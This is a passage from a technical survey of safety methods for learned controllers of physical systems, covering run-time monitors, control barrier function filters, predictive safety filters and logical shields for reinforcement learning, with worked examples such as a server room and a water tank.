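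*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate only in states the plant may soon reach. The monitor requires the range of commands the controller can issue, but no information about how the controller works. From the current state, it computes a widening cone of possible future states. If the cone contains an unsafe state, the monitor finds the boundary where the certificate equals zero and checks the part of it inside the cone. Otherwise, it does nothing more. The certificate is a neural network that is linear within each small piece of the state space, so checking each piece requires only a set of linear inequalities. If a piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

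If the monitor observes the plant every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds, each check must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. The 2ε allows ε for running the check and ε for waiting for the next result.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 100 milliseconds. A conventional verifier approved two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds, rejected a large one and timed out on another after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. For the certificate on which the verifier timed out, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. The monitor raised no alarms for the two approved certificates.

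An incorrect certificate can thus be good enough for the states that the plant visits. But the guarantee holds only if every check finishes in time, which an average of 16 milliseconds does not establish. The monitor also needs a working fail-safe, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough time to act if the plant is already close to the boundary.

### Building a safe region from stored pieces

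Jäger and colleagues object that reachability calculations may not finish in time on a small onboard computer, so their 2026 design does the most demanding computation in advance. Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. How well a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so for each narrow range of curvature they compute and store the states from which a fallback is certain to return the robot to its path without breaking the limit. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback.

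While the robot drives, the module estimates the curvature ahead and keeps only the states that are safe for every curvature the robot may meet during a recovery. The resulting region is larger than one that must be safe for every possible bend. The module can also choose between two fallbacks. The slower one can recover from more states and the faster one finishes sooner, so a recovery can start with the slower fallback and switch to the faster one. An earlier design, described in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), had one conservative region and a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, which kept the fallback in control long after each switch. In the simulations by Jäger and colleagues, recoveries with both fallbacks took about 2.5 seconds on average.

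The module was fast enough, needing 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at worst out of a 50-millisecond control step, but its predictions were less reliable. In simulations that used the same equations as the stored regions, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within 0.982 metres of its path in 4,000 runs with deliberate steering faults. On the real robot, the same rule let it stray by up to 11.44 metres. With a ten-step forecast, the robot stayed within the limit when it used either fallback alone, but broke the limit three times when both were available. Only a 15-step forecast kept it within the limit in every configuration, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres. Jäger and colleagues chose the 15-step length by trial, so the proof for the stored regions does not cover it.

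### Whether the burden has only moved

Run-time checking avoids a hard proof about the fallback, but critics can argue that it places equally hard demands on the prediction model and the computer. Mehmood and colleagues reply that conventional proofs also assume an accurate model. They do, but a fixed threshold usually leaves more room for model error because it allows for the worst command the learned controller could give, which the controller rarely gives. Suppose the uncooled server room warms by 0.6 °C per minute, but the module assumes 0.5. Under the fixed threshold, a room at 22.5 °C with u = 0.6 would peak at 25.8 °C if the module switched at the next check. The run-time check would allow the same command at 24.6 °C, and the room would then reach 27.9 °C. Reachability analysis can restore the missing margin, but only if engineers know how large the model's error might be.

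Computing time is just as much of a problem for fast machines with many variables. On a laptop, the F-16 model ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. One processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would therefore cover about 7 seconds of flight in each two-second control step, but the aircraft take about 56 seconds to reach the middle of the circle. Checking such long plans in time would need parallel processors or a simpler model. If the checks were late, the stored plan would take over from the main controller and keep the aircraft safe.

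The decision module also becomes harder to verify. In classical Simplex it evaluates one formula, whereas here it contains a simulator or a reachability program and a test for safe endings. An error in any of these can invalidate the guarantee. But engineers can now change or retrain the fallback too without a new proof.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle in a cooling plant with five minutes between commands. The model is the weaker point, since Luo and colleagues could not guarantee that future measurements would stay within hard limits in the buildings they cooled.

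## Correcting each command with control barrier functions and predictive filters

A safety filter changes a learned controller's command only as much as needed to keep the system within its limits. If the controller commands slightly too little cooling, for example, the filter increases the cooling slightly. A decision module that can only accept or reject commands would instead replace the whole command with the fallback controller's.

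Much of the theory comes from Aaron Ames, a control engineer at Caltech, and his co-authors. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes such filters as increasingly popular for uncertified controllers, including those trained by reinforcement learning or imitation.

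Small corrections can avoid some of the problems caused by switching to a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a system with only two controllers can switch rapidly back and forth between them at the edge of the safe set, which wears out actuators. Passengers also dislike a car whose only intervention is to brake as hard as it can. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) add that fast machines often have to work close to their limits, where switching to a backup manoeuvre can mean abandoning the task.

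Switching is easier to verify, though. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and a solver error can undermine the guarantee. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM, followed the Simplex pattern, and only its second version allowed for filters.

### The barrier condition

A filter can't easily use Nagumo's theorem directly, because the theorem restricts dh/dt only where h = 0. The filter would do nothing until the plant was exactly on the boundary. Some earlier methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is far too strict. In the server room, with h = 27 − T, that rule would forbid any warming, even at 15 °C.

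A control barrier function lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. If h falls as fast as this allows, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If it falls more slowly, the margin is larger still. In place of αh, engineers can use any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions* that this condition is as weak as it can be. Under mild assumptions, if some controller can keep the plant inside a bounded set h ≥ 0, then h satisfies the condition for some such function. If a disturbance pushes the plant out of the set, h becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, so the plant returns if its actuators are strong enough.

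### Finding the nearest permitted command

In many plants the command enters the equations linearly:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u. Once the state has been measured, everything here except u is a known number, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x),

with u inside the actuators' limits. A problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones very quickly. Hobbs and colleagues call a filter of this kind an active set invariance filter.

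Suppose that the filter sits directly between the learned controller and the server room's cooling, which responds at once. No changeover is needed, so every temperature up to 27 °C is safe. Since dh/dt = 0.7u − 0.5, the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ [0.5 − α(27 − T)] / 0.7.

With α = 0.1 per minute, the filter requires u ≥ 0.57 at 26 °C, u ≥ 0.29 at 24 °C and nothing at 22 °C or below. At 26 °C it would raise a proposal of 0.4 to 0.57 and leave a proposal of 0.8 unchanged. If the learned controller kept proposing no cooling, a room starting at 22 °C would reach 24.5 °C after 7 minutes and 26.75 °C after half an hour, but never 27 °C.

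"Nearest" here means the smallest squared change, which may not be the one that uses the least energy. For example, two cooling units might remove 0.5 and 0.2 °C per minute at full power. If a proposal falls short of the required cooling by 0.1 °C per minute, the filter raises the first command by 0.17 of full power and the second by 0.07, regardless of which unit uses less electricity.

A filter that makes the smallest safe change to each command can prevent a task from ever finishing. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about filters that create new resting points for the plant. For example, a robot whose goal lies behind a long flat obstacle may stop safely at the obstacle and never reach the goal, because the filter cancels the forward part of every command.

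### How the update interval limits the filter

The derivation assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously, but real controllers hold each command until the next update. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) stress that meeting the condition only at the updates does not guarantee safety.

A larger α makes the filter more permissive because it lets h fall faster. With α = 0.3 in the server room, the filter lets a room at 26 °C warm by 0.3 °C per minute. At that rate, the room reaches 27.5 °C if the next update is 5 minutes away. The worst starting point is 25.3 °C, where the filter allows the cooling to be off and the room reaches 27.8 °C by the next update.

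If the plant uses up its margin at the rate αh for Δ minutes, the margin shrinks from h to (1 − αΔ)h. It stays non-negative only if

αΔ ≤ 1.

With 5-minute updates, α can therefore be at most 0.2 per minute, and the learned controller may turn the cooling off at temperatures up to 24.5 °C. With 1-minute updates, α can be as high as 1 per minute, and the temperature limit rises to 26.5 °C. The fixed Simplex threshold for 5-minute checks was 22.5 °C, which is 2 °C below the filter's 5-minute limit. The whole difference comes from the changeover that the filter avoids.

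The room warms at a constant rate while the command is held, which makes this calculation easy. In most plants the rate changes between updates. Breeden and colleagues add a correction for this, which for a safe set with h ≥ 0 reads

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/Δ)h + ½Δη.

Here γ is between 0 and 1, and η bounds how sharply h can curve downwards before the next update. They prove that the correction is at most half as large as one based on how fast the plant's equations can vary. In simulations of a robot avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft changing its orientation, their methods completed tasks on which an earlier method failed.

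Engineers can also accept small violations and plan for them. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the plant stays in a slightly enlarged set if the error from holding commands is small enough. In the server room, engineers could keep α = 0.3 and lower the filter's limit by the worst overshoot, to about 26.2 °C. But they would gain nothing over α = 0.2, because the learned controller could still turn the cooling off only at temperatures up to 24.5 °C, and above that the filter would be stricter.

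### Limits that the command affects only indirectly

The barrier condition can't constrain the command if the command doesn't appear in dh/dt. For example, if h is the distance from a moving car to a wall ahead, dh/dt is minus the car's speed. The brake command affects the car's acceleration, so it appears only in the second derivative of h. Ames and colleagues say that most safety limits on robots have this problem.

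Their survey describes a remedy called the exponential control barrier function, which applies the condition more than once. For the car, define a second margin ν = dh/dt + p₁h and require dν/dt ≥ −p₂ν, where p₁ and p₂ are positive constants. If h and ν are both non-negative at the start, they stay non-negative. In terms of the deceleration b, the requirement is

b ≥ (p₁ + p₂)v − p₁p₂d.

With p₁ = p₂ = 1 per second and a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the filter starts braking 60 metres from the wall, although full braking at one g would stop the car in 46 metres. But it starts so gently that within a second it requires more deceleration than the available 9.8 metres per second squared, and the quadratic program has no solution. Full braking from that point would still stop the car before the wall, but the filter's safety proof no longer applies.

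This happens because h = d doesn't depend on how hard the car can brake. The condition v² ≤ 2ad includes that limit as the maximum deceleration a, so h = 2ad − v² is a better choice. The braking deceleration b now appears in the first derivative, dh/dt = 2v(b − a). Full braking makes this derivative zero, which satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues construct the same kind of barrier for a vehicle with limited thrust.

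h is a control barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, some available command meets the condition. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that with a valid barrier the program always has a solution within the command limits. Outside the safe set, the program may have no solution. In the server room with α = 0.1, for example, the filter requires full cooling at 29 °C and more cooling than is available above that. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a fallback controller for when the program has no solution.

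Repeated differentiation also amplifies sensor noise, which makes the commands jitter. For a limit that depends on a third derivative, *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) reports a design that reduced this jitter by more than 99 per cent compared with adding a safety buffer, with no loss of safety.

### Barriers built from a backup manoeuvre

When engineers can't write a good h, they can derive one from an implicit safe set. The computer simulates the backup manoeuvre and sets h to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this h is a control barrier function and the manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition inside the safe set. Since the actuators can carry out the manoeuvre, the optimisation always has a solution inside that set.

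With the four-minute changeover included again, the server room warms by 2 °C before the fallback starts cooling, so the smallest margin is h = 25 − T. With α = 0.1, the filter requires u ≥ 0.57 at 24 °C, compared with u ≥ 0.29 under the earlier barrier.

Unlike the run-time checks of Black-Box Simplex, a quadratic program needs the gradient of h as well as its value. The gradient describes how the smallest margin would change if the plant started from a slightly different state. Computing it for a plant with n state variables means solving n² additional equations alongside each simulation, or 64 for a model with eight variables.

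Singletary and colleagues avoid the gradient by blending the two commands:

u_act = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

Here u_b is the backup manoeuvre's command and β is a positive constant. Far from any limit λ is close to zero, and at the boundary it is 1, so the backup manoeuvre has full control where it is needed to keep the plant in the set. However, because λ depends only on the margin, the formula also weakens commands that would lead away from a nearby limit. A quadratic program would leave those commands unchanged.

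They first used blending on a quadrotor, which stopped from more than 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual wall. In September 2024 they installed it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that can fly under experimental software. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system passed every test. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

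The g-force test is weaker evidence for barrier functions, because the system only limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured force still went past the limits by fractions of a g, although the simplified flight model used in the design predicts no overshoot. That model treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. Singletary and colleagues believe these were the first flights of a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft under a control strategy based on barrier functions. No neural network flew the aircraft, but the proof does not depend on who or what issues the commands.

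### When the model is wrong

A filter calculates dh/dt from a model, so errors in the model affect which commands it permits. Suppose the uncooled server room actually warms by 0.6 °C per minute, the filter's model uses 0.5, and the learned controller always requests as little cooling as possible. At 27 °C the filter sets u = 5/7, but the room still warms by 0.1 °C per minute. The filter requires more cooling as the temperature rises, and with α = 0.1 and continuous updates, the temperature settles at 28 °C.

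*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies such perturbations of the plant's equations in general. In the server room, the steady violation equals the error in the warming rate divided by α, so a larger α leaves a smaller violation. But the condition αΔ ≤ 1 limits α. With 5-minute updates, the best choice is the largest allowed value, α = 0.2, and the room still settles at 27.5 °C.

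If engineers can bound the error in advance, they can prevent the violation by requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance within the bound. Hobbs and colleagues show that when the possible disturbances form a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, checking the corners is enough. For warming rates between 0.4 and 0.6 °C per minute, the filter needs to check only the faster rate. At 26 °C with α = 0.1, it then requires u ≥ 0.71 instead of 0.57.

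### Planning a short safe trajectory at every step

A predictive safety filter does not need an explicit barrier function h. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the computer searches at each step for a plan of N commands whose first command is as close as possible to the learned controller's. In the model's predictions, the plan must respect every limit on states and commands, stay where the model is reliable, and end in a backup set, here called the terminal set, which has its own simple controller. The computer sends the first command to the plant and plans again at the next step.

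When no such plan exists, the filter searches for a plan that is one step shorter. One is certain to exist if the model is exact, because the unused part of the previous plan still leads to the terminal set. After N failures in a row, the plant is in the terminal set and the simple controller takes over.

The induction is the same as in Black-Box Simplex, but Black-Box Simplex rejects a dangerous command and follows its stored plan, while a predictive filter looks for the nearest command after which the system can still be kept safe. In the server room at 26 °C, with 5-minute steps, the room must be no warmer than 27 °C at the next step, when u = 5/7 can hold it there. This requires u ≥ 0.43, the same bound the barrier gives with α = 0.2, so looking ahead has no advantage in such a simple plant. It is more useful for a system like the car, because the search accounts for the braking limit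 automatically and nobody has to derive 2ad − v².

To allow for model error, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits more and more towards the end of the plan. At step i of the plan, the limits are tighter by the fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ),

where ε sets the size of the margin and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly feedback can correct a deviation. They prove that for every ε there is some level of model error small enough for the filter to keep the plant safe with a chosen probability.

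Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing itself upright, at 180 degrees, without ever passing 185. The initial data came only from near the bottom of the swing. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the top without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits on the terminal set were 38 per cent tighter at the end of a 20-step plan. They found these values by running simulations, so the successful swing-up illustrates the theorem but doesn't prove that this margin was sufficient.

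The filter can still fail to find a plan when the plant departs slightly from its model. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem with soft limits, which penalizes plans that break the limits instead of ruling them out. This problem always has a solution, and following it brings the plant back to states from which the original filter works. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends predictive filters to plants whose model is a neural network.

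### Whether finding a barrier is any easier

One objection to these methods is that finding a valid h may be as difficult as proving the learned controller safe, because it requires knowing from which states the plant can be saved. Specialists partly agree. Hobbs and colleagues call identifying a large control invariant set the key challenge of the method, and *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) makes a similar point about finding a single barrier for a complex system, such as a robot among irregular obstacles. Singletary and colleagues explain that limited actuators cause much of the difficulty. With such limits, the largest safe set is the solution of a partial differential equation that becomes too hard to solve as variables are added. Könighofer and colleagues report that no general algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer for plants that mix continuous motion with discrete changes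 of mode.

A filter can guarantee safety with any valid h, even one whose safe set is not the largest possible, though a poor h reduces performance. Könighofer and colleagues mention affine barriers (linear functions plus a constant), which are easy to compute but exclude many safe states. For plants with polynomial equations, Ames and colleagues describe searching for polynomial barriers with sum-of-squares programming, in which a computer proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Engineers have found barriers for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control this way.

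Designing a filter is also generally easier than designing or verifying a good controller because, as Wabersich and Zeilinger note, a filter only has to keep the plant safe and need not control it well. The same barrier remains valid however often engineers retrain the learned controller, so they do the work once for each plant. These points answer the objection for machines with a simple model or a reliable safe manoeuvre, such as cars that can stop and aircraft that can turn. They do not help much with a large plant whose equations nobody knows well.

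A neural network can be trained to act as h, but the set it defines must be certified before the filter relies on it. The filter enforces whatever boundary the network has learned, so if that boundary is wrong in one region, the filter can steer the plant into danger there while still satisfying its own condition. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a larger certified set lets the robot start from more states and can make the filter less cautious, although how often the filter intervenes also depends on its design and that of the barrier.

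Certifying a learned barrier again raises the problem of verifying a neural network. If the required precision is 100 points per variable, a grid over every state of a satellite with six state variables has a trillion points, while a single path of comparable length needs about 100. The run-time monitor of Henzinger and colleagues avoids the full grid, but it can only warn that the barrier is about to become unreliable, so the satellite still needs a fail-safe.

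## Shields built from logical rules for discrete decisions

A safety filter can adjust a continuous command, such as raising cooling from 0.4 to 0.57, but a pump is either on or off and a circuit breaker is either open or closed. When a controller chooses from a short list of actions like these, a computer can work out in advance which ones are acceptable in each situation. Engineers use this calculation to build shields, which keep the controller able to obey a set of written rules.

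Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software and hardware. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues proposed them in 2015 for programs that respond continuously to inputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The shield protects the plant both during training and afterwards.

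### From written rules to permitted actions

Engineers usually write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. It can express a fixed limit, such as a maximum water level, and also a rule about timing, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The construction then has five steps:

1. Software translates the rules into an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them. The automaton reads each observation and action in turn, and its current state records whatever history the rules depend on. Breaking a rule leads to an error state.
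2. Engineers write a second automaton that describes how the plant can respond to each action. This model can be coarse, but it must include every response that the real plant could make.
3. The computer combines the two automata into a game. On each turn the controller picks an action, and an opponent representing the environment picks any response that the model allows. The controller loses if the game reaches the error state.
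4. The computer works backwards from the error state. It marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into a marked state on the next turn, whatever the controller does, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region.
5. The shield permits an action if every possible response to it leads to a state in the winning region.

The winning region is the discrete counterpart of the safe set. Every state in it has at least one permitted action, so the controller always has one available. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, for some plant that fits the model, it could then lead to a rule violation no matter what the controller did next.

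### A water tank with a slow valve

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that must never run dry or reach its capacity of 100 litres. Once per second, the controller sets the inflow valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner has to save heating energy without being given the relationship between energy use and water level, while the shield does not need to account for energy at all.

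The level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litres per second when it is closed. The automaton for the rules tracks the valve's setting and how many more seconds that setting must last, and the plant model tracks the level in whole litres. The game that combines them has 602 states, including one for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the plant model excludes.

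Suppose the valve is open and must stay open for one more second. The level could rise by 2 litres, so the controller has already lost if it is above 97. With two seconds to go, the limit is 95. Opening the valve starts a three-second wait, so the controller may do it only at 93 litres or below. The same reasoning for the other actions gives the complete shield for a valve that is free to move:

| Action | Permitted level (litres) | Worst case before the next free choice |
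|---|---|---|
| Open a closed valve | 93 or below | 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 |
| Keep an open valve open | 97 or below | 97 + 2 = 99 |
| Close an open valve | 4 or above | 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 |
| Keep a closed valve closed | 2 or above | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The controller can always recover from these worst cases. At 99 litres it can close the valve, after which the level cannot rise, and at 1 litre it can open the valve, after which the level cannot fall.

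A check covering only the next second would permit opening the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then receive enough water to reach 103. The full shield prevents this and restricts the learner very little. Of the 594 combinations of valve state and whole-litre level from 1 to 99, only nine leave the controller unable to guarantee that the water stays within its limits.

A computer built this shield in less than a second. In simulation, two standard learning algorithms found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

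### Offering a menu or replacing a bad choice

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. If the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, a pre-shield offers only "keep closed". A post-shield lets the learner propose opening the valve but keeps it closed.

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of allowed actions. Several popular algorithms have versions that do, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025). A post-shield works with any controller, including one that has finished training, but it can disrupt training that is still under way, because when the shield replaces the learner's proposed action, the reward results from the replacement. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the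 reward to the replacement action. Either kind of shield normally has to stay in place after training, since the learner may never have learned to avoid what the shield blocks.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the post-shield takes the first safe one. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while another robot circled the middle. The only learner to find the best route ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield overruled it.

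### Bounding the chance of a violation

An absolute guarantee must hold for every response in the model, however unlikely. If a gust could blow a drone into a building from anywhere on its route, an absolute shield could not permit the flight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), by Nils Jansen and colleagues, introduced a less strict shield. It models the plant as a Markov decision process, which gives a probability for each possible result of an action.

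Let r_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of breaking a rule within h steps of state s. It is 1 if s already breaks a rule. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′ and P is its probability. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a chosen threshold ε. The number of steps has to be finite because, over unlimited time, even a very rare accident can become almost certain.

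Könighofer and colleagues tested such shields on a simulated drone that learned to deliver packages between buildings. In each cell of a grid, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. Three drones had shields that looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and a fourth learned without a shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, and the drone with a zero threshold took a long detour around a building. The two drones whose shields tolerated some risk learned faster and earned higher rewards than the other two.

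However, the threshold applies to each decision separately, so risks can add up. Suppose ε is 0.1, and in each of four steps the controller can choose either a harmless action or one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The shield allows the dangerous action every time because the controller could choose harmless actions from then on. A controller that chooses the dangerous action in all four steps has a 34 per cent chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴).

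*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce a limit on total risk without also blocking some controllers that meet it. For example, a plant might move to one of two states with equal probability, each offering a harmless action and a fatal one, with total risk limited to 50 per cent. A controller that would take the fatal action in only one state meets this limit, but a controller that would take it in both does not. The shield observes only the state the plant reaches, so it cannot tell these controllers apart. It must either block some acceptable controllers or let an unacceptable one through.

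Heck and colleagues' shields deliberately block some acceptable controllers. They start by permitting only the safest actions, then add others from records of the controller's past choices, each time checking that the worst permitted behaviour stays within the overall risk limit. In a battery-management test, a controller trained without regard to safety had a 47.9 per cent chance of reaching a forbidden state. An existing type of probabilistic shield permitted all of its actions and left that risk unchanged. The new shield kept the risk within a 5 per cent limit and permitted 84.8 per cent of the controller's choices, compared with 77.1 per cent under an absolute shield. For a drone moving at random under the same limit, however, the new shield permitted no more than the absolute one.

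### When the state is only partly known

All of these shields need the plant's current state as input. If the measurements are consistent with several states, the shield has to work with a belief, which describes the states the plant might be in. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), the winning region consists of beliefs instead of single states, and an action must be safe for every state in the current belief. For example, if the tank's gauge could be wrong by up to 2 litres, the shield would allow opening the valve only at readings of 91 or below and closing it only at 6 or above.

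Finding the best policy for such plants is very hard, and no algorithm can exist for some versions of the problem. According to Könighofer and colleagues, engineers can still build conservative shields that permit only some of the safe actions.

### A guarantee about the model

Like the proofs for fallbacks and filters, this one holds only for the model. If high mains pressure pushed 3 litres per second into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the level to 102. In the game, any response outside the model is a win for the controller, so once the shield detects one, it permits every action. A plant that relies on a shield therefore needs a separate fallback for when the model fails.

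Könighofer and colleagues accept that a shield cannot prevent a danger that its model leaves out. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable, because nobody can say which actions are unsafe without knowing roughly what those actions do. The model doesn't have to be precise. Engineers who suspect high pressure can allow for an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, which lowers the threshold for opening the valve from 93 to 90 litres. This is a good answer for a tank, whose possible flows are easy to bound, but a weaker one for a plant in which engineers may not have thought of every response.

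Writing the model also takes a lot of work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) cite this work and a lack of convenient software as reasons why researchers have seldom used shields. Their new library connects shields to standard learning tools, but it generates models automatically only for a family of simple grid worlds.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that uses a partly learned model. Engineers specify which results each action can have, and the computer estimates the probability of each result while the controller trains. At first the estimates are wide ranges, and the shield uses the worst value in each. In most of five simulated tasks, the shield allowed about as many violations during training as one given the true probabilities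 from the start.

It does not restore a strict guarantee. To collect data, the learner picked a random action in 5 per cent of steps, even if the shield forbade it. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5 per cent. Often no action met the threshold, so the shield permitted only the least dangerous ones.

The length of the look-ahead mattered just as much. In one task, the learner chose between two roads of 100 steps, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes when the look-ahead was 75 steps or less, but always safe when it was 100 steps.

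People who know the plant could catch some modelling errors by reviewing what the shield permits, but shields are often hard to interpret, as Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They therefore generate decision trees that explain why the shield permits or blocks each action. In their experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

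The rules can also be incomplete. For example, a drone can obey every rule against collisions by never taking off. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shields that also block actions that could trap the system in a loop where it never reaches one of its goals.

### How quickly the game grows

The time needed to solve the game is proportional to its size, and each added component multiplies that size. One tank has about 600 states, but four tanks that share a water supply have about 130 billion. The search that Jagtap and colleagues used to build a fallback grows in the same way.

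Engineers usually keep the model small by leaving out everything that does not affect safety. For an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, Alshiekh and colleagues built a shield that used only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board, while the learner worked from images of the whole screen. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. However, Pranger and Könighofer say that their own tool, which they believe is the only one available for probabilistic plants, works only for small models because it stores every state separately. The two statements are probably compatible, because an environment with billions of states may need a far smaller model for its safety rules. Leaving things out helps less with the four tanks, because all four levels matter and engineers cannot treat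 the tanks separately when they share a supply.

A computer can also use the time between two decisions to analyse only the states that the plant could reach in the next few steps. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues notes that this calculation has no guaranteed maximum duration, so it suits plants that can safely wait for an answer. For example, it might suit a pumping station that can hold its current settings for another minute, but not an aircraft approaching another aircraft.

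## Blocking learned actions when the model is uncertain or conditions are unfamiliar

The proofs for fallbacks, filters and shields all require a plant model that engineers trust. A large cooling system or chemical process may have no such model, only years of operating records and a neural network trained on them. The network's forecasts tend to be good in conditions that the records cover and can be badly wrong elsewhere. An uncertainty gate estimates how reliable each forecast is and switches to a fallback controller when the estimate is too low.

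Supporters of this approach doubt that engineers will ever build the missing models. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* that building such a model takes substantial work for each plant, and that engineers must repeat this work as equipment, raw materials and operating conditions change. But most plants already store records of many past start-ups and adjustments.

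### Lack of data and noise in the plant

A forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that a learner cannot eliminate, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about how accurate its estimates are. In the server room, a forecast of the temperature five minutes from now has aleatoric uncertainty because the temperature depends partly on how hard the computers will work, which past data cannot fully reveal. If nobody has run the room at 30 per cent cooling in summer, a forecast for that command also has epistemic uncertainty, which a few days of trying it would reduce.

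Uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from missing data call for different responses. Noise requires a permanent safety margin, even after control passes to the fallback, because the fallback is subject to the same noise. Missing data is a good reason to hand over control, provided the fallback does not depend on the same data. A gate that measured only total uncertainty would keep interrupting the learned controller in noisy but familiar conditions.

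If several models each forecast a mean and a variance, simple arithmetic separates the two:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means.

The first term estimates the noise, and the second estimates the effect of missing data.

### Four ways to spot an unreliable forecast

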